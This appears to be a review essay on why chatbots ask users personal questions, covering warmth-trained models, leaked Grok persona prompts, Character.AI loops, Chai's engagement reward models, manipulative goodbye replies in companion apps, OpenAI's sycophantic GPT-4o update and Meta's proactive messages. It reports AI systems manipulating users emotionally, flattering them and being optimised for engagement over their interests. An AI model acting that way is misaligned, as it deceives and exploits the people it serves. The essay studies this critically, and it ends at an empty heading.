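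The warm models' error rates were also 7.4 percentage points higher on average than those of the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Two models that the researchers trained on cold versions of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the errors. Instructing models to be warm through a system prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

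Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the models' tone, but their training also changed the accuracy of the answers. This makes it more plausible that training for warmth could also lead models to ask unsolicited personal questions. However, the study measured errors and agreement with users' false beliefs, not how often the models asked about people's lives. The training method might even have discouraged such questions, because the warmer replies had to keep the original content. The warm models' answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877.

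The experiment suggests that an emotional disclosure can make a warm chatbot less accurate. When the researchers added a statement of sadness to a question, the gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew from 6.8 to 11.9 percentage points. Someone who tells a warm chatbot they are unhappy before asking about their medication may therefore get a worse answer than if they had asked only about the medication.

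### An interviewer that rarely probed

An interview should be a good place to see whether models probe out of habit. For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built InterviewBot, a voice chatbot based on a version of GPT-4o. It interviewed 15 university students about how they used AI, in and outside their studies, and how they thought it would affect jobs. The researchers gave it an outline and told it to adapt its follow-up questions naturally and build on people's answers, but otherwise left the model largely unchanged.

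They then classified all 428 of InterviewBot's turns. In 34.1%, it only acknowledged or restated what the person had said. Just 4.9% were *deepening probes*, which asked for an example or more detail about an answer.

The second figure is a minimum, because the researchers put turns with two or more questions in a separate category. If all 66 of those turns included a probe, the share would rise to about 20%. InterviewBot asked many questions, but most moved the interview to the next part of the outline.

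This is evidence against the idea that models press for more detail whatever the subject. Zhan and colleagues' trial adds to that evidence, because its benign chatbots had no outline to get through and still rarely asked for personal data. But neither study tested how a model responds when someone tells it about something painful. A deepening probe also isn't necessarily personal. A student asked for an example of how they use ChatGPT may reveal nothing more private than how they write essays.

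The study had no human interviewers for comparison, so it can't show whether InterviewBot probed less than a person would have. Zhang and colleagues also describe their percentages as a snapshot of one version of one model, and a newer one may behave differently.

A friend who hears bad news might ask what happened, or might just say how sorry they are. A model could learn either response from its training text, so imitation is a weaker reason to expect personal questions than it first seems. InterviewBot's acknowledgments weren't very convincing. One participant complained that it kept saying "wow, that's interesting", though another liked it when the chatbot rephrased their answers, because this made it seem to be listening.

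None of these studies counted the personal questions that a model asks, without being told to, when someone confides in it. Ibrahim and colleagues' models would suit such a test. Researchers could give the warm, cold and original versions the same messages, some about a breakup and some about a spreadsheet error, and count the personal questions in the replies. If the original versions asked about people's lives mostly after the emotional messages, that would support imitation as the explanation, though human raters' preferences could also have contributed. If only the warm versions did so, the warmth training would be the more likely cause.

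### When people want a chatbot to ask

Some people welcome personal questions. One of Cox and colleagues' participants found the chat about tastes "more boring because the questions were less introspective". Another was disappointed that the stranger, after promising not to save the conversation, asked about nothing they would consider a secret. But these people had signed up for a task called "Talk to a chatbot about yourself", so they had invited personal questions, unlike someone asking for help with an email.

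Disclosure can also make people feel better. Frattaroli combined the results of 146 randomized studies and found that disclosing one's thoughts improved well-being, as *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots* reports. Ho and colleagues had 98 people chat online with what they believed was either a chatbot or a person. According to the summary in *Replika in the Metaverse*, people who disclosed to the supposed chatbot benefited as much emotionally, relationally and psychologically as those who disclosed to a person. Talking about feelings rather than facts was key to the psychological benefits.

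A person wrote the replies in both groups, so the experiment suggests that believing the listener is a machine doesn't spoil the benefits, but not that a chatbot's own replies would help as much. With only 98 people, it could also have missed a modest difference.

Even if disclosure helps, a chatbot may not need to keep asking questions to encourage it. Five of the 15 people InterviewBot interviewed said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel watched or judged. But one said they hadn't felt the need to give deeper answers, so some people may need more encouragement.

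Cox and colleagues also mention a study by Park and colleagues in which a chatbot prompted people to write about their thoughts and feelings, a technique called expressive writing. People disclosed more emotion and found the writing easier when the chatbot didn't follow up. Someone who wants to express what is troubling them may therefore be better off with a single prompt than with a series of questions.

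## Questions written into a role: Grok's companions and Character.AI's characters

People who confide in a chatbot are often talking to a character, such as a girlfriend, a therapist or a vampire. Zhan and colleagues showed that a system prompt is enough to make a model ask for personal information, but they wrote their prompts for an experiment. Companies rarely publish the prompts they use for their characters.

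In August 2025, the website for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was exposing the prompts for its personas, as 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The OECD's incident record, *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), cites coverage from August 18. Anyone could find the prompts by choosing "View Page Source" in their browser, according to a Mashable article that iwirednews reposted as *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (2025).

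### What the Grok prompts asked for

404 Media found prompts for a doctor, a therapist, a conspiracy theorist and Ani, a romantic anime character. The conspiracy theorist's prompt included the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

Evidence in a company's own words that connects questions with engagement is rare. xAI also had reason to know that such wording matters, because a month earlier it had partly blamed an instruction to "keep it engaging" for offensive posts by Grok's account on X (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). But the line is weak evidence of prying, since a conspiracy theorist's follow-up questions might be about the moon landing rather than the user's life, and "engaged" might only mean interested.

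The line also doesn't seem to have been a general rule for Grok's characters. It is missing from copies of the prompts for Ani, Rudy (a children's storyteller) and Bad Rudy (Rudy's foul-mouthed double). A GitHub user, cyoungberg, posted these copies in *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, which looks like a settings file from the app.

Such copies need more caution than what reporters saw on the site. Purported instructions for Ani were already circulating on July 14, 2025, the day Musk announced the character, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. A separate copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, matches cyoungberg's almost word for word, including the misspelling "codepedent". cyoungberg's file has a blank for Ani's tone of voice, which the other copy fills with a sentence that cyoungberg's file lists elsewhere, for one stage of the relationship. This makes a forgery unlikely, though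 xAI may have changed the prompt many times.

Prompt Master's *xAI Grok System Prompts*, part of a course on writing prompts, has the fullest text for some other personas. *Grok Personas*, an online summary, gives the same opening lines for them.

| Persona | Instructions about questions | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist | Ask follow-up questions to keep "the human engaged" | Grok's site, via 404 Media |
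| Therapist | Ask "insightful questions" | Grok's site, via iwirednews |
| Doctor | Ask "probing questions" if the problem is vague | Prompt Master's copy |
| Romantic companion | Ask the user's name, sexual orientation and desired type | Prompt Master's copy |
| Ani | Avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic | cyoungberg's copy |
| Rudy | Ask what story the child wants | cyoungberg's copy |

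Some of these are clarifying questions. Rudy needs to know which story the child wants, and a doctor character needs to ask about symptoms. It is less clear that the romantic companion needs to ask about sexual orientation. The answer affects what kind of lover the model should play, but the user's answer about the type they desire might well have been enough. Sexual orientation is also one of the more sensitive facts a company can hold about someone.

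The therapist's questions could be necessary too, but xAI gave users contradictory signals about whether to answer them. A visible disclaimer said that Grok was "not a therapist" and advised people not to share personally identifying information, but xAI's instructions in the page's source code told Grok to behave "exactly like a real, compassionate therapist".

Ani's prompt has almost nothing about questions. The settings file includes an opening line in which Ani asks the user's name, but another setting suggests xAI had switched the openers off. Most of the prompt describes Ani's character. She is 22, grew up in a small town with a dog called Dominus, and is the user's "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" girlfriend. The model is supposed to tell stories from Ani's life that relate to what the user is sharing, which could encourage people to share more in return.

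xAI also found a way to reward disclosure without asking for it. The settings file has instructions for a "romance meter", in which a model awards points for the user's messages. Early in the relationship, opening up about "their life, hardships, dreams" earns one to three points, while a light romantic comment earns five to ten. Users who reach a higher level can get Ani to change outfits.

The point system looks more like a game to keep people playing than a way to collect data. The points don't depend on whether a user's hardship is real, flirting earns more points than confiding, and the instructions don't mention recording what the user discloses. xAI could still have kept the answers.

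### How a character comes to ask

A prompt that doesn't mention personal questions can still lead the model to ask them. When someone opens a chat with Ani, the model receives the description of Ani and the user's message as one continuous text and predicts what comes next.

Suppose the user writes that they got home late after drinks with people from work. In the stories, scripts and forum posts that models train on, a jealous girlfriend who hears this often asks who was there, so the model is likely to ask the same, even though nobody at xAI wrote anything about colleagues. With a therapist's prompt, the model might ask how the evening made the user feel, and with a best friend's prompt, it might ask whether the user's crush turned up.

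The question then becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the user replies that Sam was there, the text now contains a name and a character who asks about names, so a question about Sam is likely to follow. The questions can become more intrusive this way even if the prompt doesn't change.

In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), a data-ethics teacher similarly argued, about a different Grok prompt, that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still just predicting the next word. That is a little too simple, because developers also train models to follow instructions, but it helps explain why a few adjectives can affect behavior that the prompt doesn't cover.

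*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) has better evidence that a role can change what a model does without an explicit instruction. Sixteen models nearly always acknowledged being AI under neutral prompts, but did so only 22.7% of the time when playing a neurosurgeon. Adding one sentence that told them to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised the figure to 66.6%. Describing the persona as role-play instead lowered it to 12.4%. An operator could perhaps reduce a jealous character's prying with a similar added sentence, though the experiment didn't test personal questions.

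Jealousy might also come from training. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes users of Replika, another companion app, sharing experiences of possessive chatbots, and suggests that training to maximize engagement could cause this behavior. The copies of Ani's prompt would make this fairly easy to test in Grok. Researchers could give the same model the full prompt, the prompt without its lines about jealousy, and no persona at all, and count the personal questions each time.

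Tests of the finished product show what users encounter, but they can't separate these causes. Common Sense Media tested Grok for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) between November 2025 and January 2026, using accounts for teenagers. Its testers found companions that acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends. The app still had relationship levels, and it used "streaks" and push notifications to bring people back. Grok's public account on X, which doesn't play a romantic role, also kept ending its replies with questions, so romantic personas can't be the only reason Grok asks them.

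The therapist and conspiracy modes were available during those tests, although Social Media Today had treated the exposed personas as unreleased the previous August. Ani may have changed more. *Ani*, a profile on the fan site Tech Dev Notes, describes the character as "Subtly Overly Possessive" and says she "secretly desires" to be the user's girlfriend, though it still mentions extreme jealousy.

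xAI has since become SpaceXAI and released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, as Hall (2026) reported for 9to5Mac. The 2025 prompts may be a poor guide to how its characters behave now. The company does have a commercial reason to keep offering romantic ones. Sexual uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to a report covered by Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*.

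### "Can I ask you a question?"

If a chatbot's role explains its questions, different characters should ask different questions. But in mid-2024, some Character.AI users complained that their characters had all started to sound the same.

One of them, bardbqstard, liked to talk to several versions of Astarion, a character from *Baldur's Gate*. She told 404 Media, for *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*, that she noticed a change around June 22. Her bots got stuck in loops "such as 'can I ask you a question'", or said they would do something and then didn't. They seemed to remember only the last message or two, and she could no longer tell one Astarion from another. Someone else was tired of bots that kept "smirking" and feeling "a pang of" something.

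Character.AI said it hadn't made any major changes. A spokesperson added that the company was always testing small ones, so some users might have encountered a test version that behaved differently.

These complaints come from a handful of people on a forum where users go to complain, and nobody counted how often the question appeared. But the problem doesn't seem to have been confined to one week. RoboRhythms' advice article *Fixing common Character AI roleplay problems* describes bots that rephrase a question after the user has answered it, ask for confirmation, and then ask another version of it.

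The phrase "can I ask you something?" could easily come from romantic fiction, where characters say it to build suspense before a confession. Smirks and pangs are familiar from the same genre. But this doesn't explain why users noticed a sudden change, since the bots had presumably been trained on plenty of fiction before June 22.

Users will usually reply "sure" to "can I ask you a question?" If a company trained its model on the platform's own chats, or rewarded it for getting another message, the model could start using the line more often. That would be a form of training for engagement, but nothing in Character.AI's reply to 404 Media confirms that the company does this.

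The loop may also be a fault in how the model handles a conversation. Models tend to repeat phrases that already appear several times in the text they are continuing. A model with a very short memory could also ask for permission again because the user's "yes" is no longer in its context. And the model may not have a question ready when it asks for permission, so it has to come up with one in its next reply, where another dramatic pause may be the likelier continuation.

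None of these causes is established, and several could have contributed. Character.AI could narrow them down by checking whether the loops began with a particular model or test. Outsiders would now struggle to check this, because the company has replaced several older models with a set called PipSqueak 2, as 404 Media reported in *‘Lobotomized’*.

The complaints provide some evidence against two explanations. If various characters all ask the same thing, their individual personas probably aren't the reason. And repeatedly asking permission to ask a question, without ever asking it, is a very bad way to collect data.

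### When the question is part of a story

A company could defend its characters' questions as fiction. If a user is playing a widowed knight and a vampire asks how his wife died, the question is for the knight. The user can answer that she died of plague without disclosing anything about their own life. They also chose a story with a vampire in it, so they more or less invited dark questions.

This is a good defense of a lot of role-play. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed Character.AI users and measured self-disclosure in donated chats. Its instructions for classifying messages excluded cases where the user was only discussing the experiences of a character they were playing.

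The defense is much weaker when only the chatbot has a character. Ani has a hometown, a dog and a taste in music, but the prompt gives the user no role except Ani's boyfriend or girlfriend. When Ani asks about their day, they can only talk about their real day unless they invent one. The same is true of Grok's therapist, which has fictional qualifications but may be talking to people who want real help.

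Even a user who is playing a character may answer as themselves. Someone playing the knight might describe their own divorce because it suits the scene, or because it is easier to talk about in character. The vampire's question would be the same whether the user answered as themselves or as the knight, and the model may be unable to distinguish the two.

People seem to disclose more when a chatbot is like a companion. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users revealed personal data in more than 35% of turns in companion-like interactions, compared with 18% to 20% when they used ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant. The role may not have caused the difference, since people might turn to a companion when they already want to talk about themselves.

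The company can store a user's answer whether it describes the user or the character the user is playing. Character.AI's characters have promised confidentiality to people whose chats the company stored, but a character's promise doesn't stop anyone at the company from reading them. Nothing in a stored chat marks which parts are true, either. Someone who later searches it for personal information could find out about the user's real divorce, or could wrongly conclude that the user is a widower because the user's character is one.

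## Training for longer conversations: Chai's chatbots

Character.AI didn't tell 404 Media whether it rewards its models for getting another message out of the user, but a competitor, Chai Research, has published a paper about doing so. Its app, Chai, has chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, and the company is unusually open about wanting people to keep talking to them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain how the company scored its chatbots' replies and what happened when it tried the scores on real users.

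### How Chai scored replies

Irvine and colleagues considered it slow and expensive to pay people to compare replies, and thought raters would struggle to judge how engaging a reply was. They used what people did in the app instead:

- **Continuing:** in the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message, and as unengaging if the conversation ended there. A stricter version required two more messages.
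- **Retrying:** a reply counted against the chatbot if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
- **Rating:** the app asked users to give 5% of replies between one and four stars.

The researchers trained small reward models, mostly based on GPT-2, on 50 million partial conversations with these labels. The models estimated how likely a reply was to be engaging, given the last few messages.

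The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, further trained on novels. Irvine and colleagues had found that ordinary conversational data made the chatbot bland. At each turn, it wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This method, called *best-of-N* selection (here N is four), changes which replies people see without changing the kinds of replies the chatbot writes.

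Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four made conversations 13.6% longer, but the researchers stayed with four. Using 16 cost more and risked slowing the chatbot down, and when they added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

### The live tests

The researchers randomly assigned app users to a chatbot with or without a reward model. In the most informative test, they followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with no reward model.

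| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users retried | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had returned without a reward model, a 30% improvement would bring the figure to 13%.

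Rewarding replies that kept users talking lengthened conversations the most, but rewarding replies that users didn't retry brought more of them back. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so this difference is probably real. The replies that prolong a conversation evidently differ somewhat from those that bring users back the next month, and a company's choice of which to reward could affect how its chatbots behave.

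The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with a few results still marked "X". Conversations grew by up to 70% according to its summary, but the largest gain in the body is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The averages also leave out every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have skewed them, so the tests show little about the people who talked to Chai the most. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500.

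### How the reward could favor a personal question

The numbers in this example are invented. A user tells a Chai character that work was exhausting. One candidate reply only sympathizes, and the user has a 0.62 chance of answering it. Another sympathizes in the same words, then asks whether the user has anyone to come home to, and its chance of an answer is 0.71.

Suppose the chance of an answer, *p*, stays the same after every reply. The user sends at least one more message with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on. Adding these together gives the expected number of further messages:

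*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*)

For the plain reply, the expected number of further messages is 0.62 / 0.38, or 1.63. With the question, it is 0.71 / 0.29, or 2.45. Raising the chance of an answer by nine percentage points makes the rest of the conversation 50% longer, because each extra answer gives the chatbot another turn.

The reward model only has to learn that replies like the second one get more answers, not why they do. It will then score them higher, whether or not anyone at the company wanted the chatbot to ask personal questions.

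The 50% increase depends on every later chatbot reply being as hard to ignore as the first. If the chatbot asks once and then returns to plain sympathy, the expected number is 0.71 × (1 + 1.63), or 1.87, only about 15% more than with no question. The user might also get tired of questions, which would lower *p*.

Best-of-N selection can make a fairly rare question common. If each candidate reply has a 10% chance of including a personal question, and the reward model always scores those replies highest, users will see one 34% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.9⁴) and 57% of the time with eight. But selection can't produce personal questions if the chatbot never writes them. In Chai's case, they would have to come from what the model had learned from novels and other text, so imitation and the reward would both be part of the cause.

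Personal questions plausibly get more replies. In Zhan and colleagues' trial, people answered more than 80% of the questions from two of the chatbots, though the trial didn't measure how often people responded to messages without a question. The continuation label also doesn't depend on why somebody responds. In its simplest version, a reply that refuses to answer counts as much in the chatbot's favor as one that reveals a secret.

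Chai's retry button could limit this, because users who find a question creepy can ask for a different reply. The reward model that predicted both signals would learn to score such questions lower. The version of the chatbot that used this reward model also had the best retention.

Irvine and colleagues didn't report how often their chatbots asked questions, or how personal the questions were, with or without the reward. They mention the number of questions only as a measure other researchers have used to evaluate chatbots. The link between Chai's reward and prying is therefore an inference, but it should be testable, because the company released its models and the labelled conversations. A researcher could add a personal question to each of a few thousand replies and see whether the reward model's scores went up.

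### What Chai has done since

According to the timeline in Chai Research's *Strategic Round II*, in May 2023 the company also used reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends", which in the invented example means raising *p*. Unlike choosing among four replies, this training changes the chatbot itself, so if personal questions did raise *p*, the chatbot would start writing more of them.

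According to the timeline, later training methods raised engagement by 20% in March 2024 and 15% in March 2025. In November 2025, Chai began research on larger models to increase "user revenue and screentime", and it reports that both rose by 25% after an upgrade the next month. Chai doesn't describe how the chatbots' behavior changed. A larger model might hold people's attention simply by writing better stories.

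Chai's own figures warrant some caution. The 2023 paper says the app has "millions of daily users", but Chai's timeline lists about 500,000 seven months later. A press release carried by WFMJ says Chai's users spend 196% more time in its app than ChatGPT's users do in ChatGPT. That comparison isn't very meaningful, since many people open ChatGPT to get an answer and leave.

Chai now makes more than $100 million a year, according to PR Newswire's July 2026 press release *Conversation with CHAI AI*. In the release, the company also announces a new safety system, which it introduced while Apple was reviewing the app, and says it wants to delight its customers and protect their long-term wellbeing.

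### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The moment when a user says goodbye is a good place to look for the effects of a reward like Chai's. The continuation label would favor "You're leaving already?" over a polite farewell, because the question often gets an answer and the farewell usually ends the conversation.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when people leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot, and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

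In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is for mental wellness, and none of its replies used any.

Chai is the only one of the five companies whose reward for continuing a conversation is discussed here, yet it had the lowest rate. This doesn't fit well with the idea that such a reward produces clingy chatbots. The other companies might use similar rewards without publishing them, or write more possessive characters. Chai's retry signal might also have discouraged the worst replies. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behavior comes from optimization, developers' prompts or some side effect of training.

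Pressing the user with questions was one of six tactics and appeared in 19.8% of the manipulative replies, or about 74 of the 1,000 goodbyes in the five apps. Most of the examples are about the departure rather than the user's private life. The closest to an intrusive question is "Are you going somewhere?", an example in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The audit is therefore better evidence that companion chatbots ask questions to keep users from leaving than that they ask them to get personal information.

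To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and send a goodbye, then randomly varied Jessie's reply. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
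|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

The pressing questions got people to send about six times as many messages as the neutral farewell, but also made readers significantly more inclined to quit. The hint of something left unsaid got over 15 times as many messages as the neutral farewell, with no significant effect on quitting. Rewarding a chatbot for getting the next message would favor both tactics, but rewarding it when users come back the next month might discourage only the pressing questions.

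The hint works much like the "can I ask you a question?" that annoyed Character.AI's users. In both cases, the chatbot signals that something is coming but holds it back.

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people answered the other tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. The person repeated that they were leaving in 75.4% of them and replied politely in 42.8%. One person told the chatbot that it had been "more than enough", and Chai's simplest scheme would have counted a message like that as evidence that the chatbot was engaging.

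The participants said goodbye because the software told them to when their paid time was up, so they may have been less eager to go than someone who needed to be somewhere else. They had also only just met Jessie. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked about equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but both are far shorter than a relationship of several months.

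### Romance and long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 users who had talked to chatbots for much longer and had suffered psychological harm, such as coming to believe that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that their chatbot was conscious. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. There were 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a version of Google's Gemini label them using 28 categories, and checked a sample by hand. Gemini's labels matched those of the human majority 77.9% of the time.

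When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long, on average, as it was after other messages. This correlation doesn't show that romance keeps people talking, or that a company that rewarded long conversations would get flirtatious chatbots.

People may declare their love because they are already absorbed in a long conversation. Loneliness could also make someone both more romantic and more talkative. The subject of a conversation also affects its length, whatever the chatbot does. A romantic role-play can last all night, while a question about a spreadsheet might take five minutes.

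The statistical method adds another difficulty, because Moore and colleagues accounted for how far through its conversation each message came. At the halfway point, a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left and a 200-message conversation has 100. Anything more common in long conversations will therefore seem to predict that many more messages are coming, even if it does nothing to prolong the conversation.

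In their summary, the researchers write that such topics "could promote or result from" excessive use, and the data support no stronger claim. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". Testing whether these themes cause longer conversations would require randomly varying whether a chatbot returns a user's affection, which would be hard to justify with people vulnerable to delusions.

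In these logs, the chatbot may often have been following the user's lead. It was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. None of the 28 categories covers whether the chatbot asked a personal question, so the study can't show whether such questions were also more common in long conversations.

### How ratings made ChatGPT a flatterer

The best-documented case of user feedback changing a chatbot's manner involves flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or good judgment. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

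In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

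Nobody had set out to make the model flatter users, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the people who tried it in a small live test seemed to like it. A company that judged its chatbots by conversation length could similarly miss a rise in personal questions, because that measure would look good.

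The episode doesn't show that ratings cause prying. OpenAI's account doesn't mention an increase in personal questions, and a thumbs-up measures something different from whether a user sends another message. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

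OpenAI first edited the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm before it restored the old model. This makes it harder to find out why a chatbot asks personal questions by changing its prompt. If the questions stop, the old prompt may have caused them, or the new one may be suppressing a tendency that came from training.

### Whether longer use is a sign of value

Companies can reasonably reply that people spend time on things they like. Irvine and colleagues assume that users who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper about Chai's chatbots, measures engagement as the average time per visiting user for much the same reason. Chai Research says in *Applied Research* that engagement and revenue rise only when the company makes its AI better.

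Many of Chai's users are there for interactive stories, which, like novels, can hold people's attention without manipulating them. The thirty-day test also gives the company some support, because politeness might keep somebody in a conversation for another minute but is unlikely to bring them back a month later. Rewarding replies that people didn't retry also improved retention more than rewarding replies that kept them talking, which suggests that people returned partly because they liked what the chatbot wrote. Retention matters to larger companies too, including Meta, which has had its chatbots send follow-up messages to bring people back.

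But people can spend more time chatting without enjoying it more. In De Freitas and colleagues' second experiment, people who got the hint about one more thing stayed much longer than those who got a plain farewell. Both groups rated how much they had expected to enjoy continuing at an average of about 57 out of 100.

People can also get exactly what they want from a chatbot and still regret it. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use, and traced users' dependence to being able to get anything they want with very little effort. The posts came from people who chose to write about a problem, so they can't show how common it is, and some researchers doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful category. But a month of heavy use by one of these users would count as a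 success in Chai's retention figures.

The same problem affects the figures for Talkie, which Apple removed from its App Store in November 2026 over sexual content. Users of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart reportedly spend an average of more than 70 minutes a day on the apps, according to company documents described in IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). That average could include both people who are enjoying a story and people who keep trying to end the conversation.

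A company could separate them by asking users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed and whether any question had bothered them. It could then train its chatbots on those answers as well as on chat length. Developers can also reward a model for asking only what a task needs, though that is harder to define for a companion than for an assistant.

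## Meta's chatbots: follow-up messages, memory and advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes most of its money from targeted advertising, so personal facts about users are useful to it. It has also trained chatbots to start conversations and kept records of what people tell them. Its chatbots are therefore a reasonable place to check whether companies use chatbots' personal questions to help advertisers.

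### Project Omni

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling company whose freelancers were working for Meta on Project Omni. The project trained chatbots to message users first and bring up earlier conversations. The chatbots were made in Meta's AI Studio, where anyone can create a character without programming.

The project was meant to benefit users and eventually to improve "re-engagement and user retention", according to the guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. This wording is much clearer than the line about keeping "the human engaged" in Grok's conspiracy theorist prompt.

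The guidelines also set limits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). A chatbot could follow up only with someone who had sent at least five messages in the past 14 days, and it couldn't send another follow-up if that person ignored the first. It had to stay in character and avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had mentioned them first. Freelancers used an internal Meta tool to check that the messages were friendly, relevant and within the rules.

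In one example, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wrote that it hoped the user was having "a harmonious day" and asked whether they had discovered any new favorite soundtracks or composers. It then offered to recommend something for their next movie night.

This is a mild question, and someone who enjoys talking about films with a chatbot might be glad to get it. But the user hadn't asked for anything. The chatbot's offer of recommendations gives it a reason to ask, since it can recommend better films if it knows what the person likes. A chatbot that writes first can use offers like this to make many personal questions look like clarifying questions. The chatbot in *Power of Words* did something similar when it offered reminders, although those didn't exist and film recommendations presumably would.

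The exception for subjects the user has already mentioned could lead to much more personal questions. If someone tells a character on Monday that they are getting divorced, the reported rules would apparently allow the character to ask on Thursday how the divorce is going, so the people who confide the most could get the most personal follow-ups. The published examples are only about films and music, so it isn't clear how often this would happen.

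Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing follow-up messages, according to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*. But The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* reports that Meta wouldn't tell Business Insider which of the features were already public. The guidelines therefore show what Meta wanted the chatbots to do, but not how many people received a follow-up message.

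The Project Omni documents are still some of the best evidence for the engagement explanation. According to SiliconANGLE, they describe chatbots that ask on-topic questions to keep people engaged. Meta planned for its chatbots to ask these questions, whereas Chai's reward could have favored questions without anyone intending it.

The financial evidence is weaker, because Meta's revenue forecasts don't show how much it expected to earn from people chatting with its bots. Engadget connects the project to forecasts of $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025, and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035. But according to SiliconANGLE, most of that was supposed to come from sharing revenue with companies that use Meta's Llama models.

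### What contractors saw in the chats

The next month, Business Insider spoke to four contract workers who reviewed people's conversations with Meta's AI. They had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Many people talked to the AI as they would to a friend or romantic partner, and some sent selfies or explicit photos.

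The contractors also said that unredacted personal data was more common in their work for Meta than in similar projects for other companies. This could be because other companies remove more of the data before contractors read the chats, rather than because people tell Meta's chatbots more.

Four contractors' recollections also can't show how common such disclosures are, especially since they may not have seen a typical sample of conversations. More importantly, their accounts don't establish whether the chatbots asked for the phone numbers and photos or people volunteered them.

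Meta told Smith that it has strict policies on access to personal data and limits what contractors see. It also said that contractors on personalization projects may see certain personal information, as its privacy policies and AI terms allow. Contractors may therefore see a user's answers to a character's questions.

In mid-2025, Meta began warning people not to share intimate details in Meta AI's public feed, after many had apparently done so without realizing that others could see their chats.

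### What Meta AI remembers

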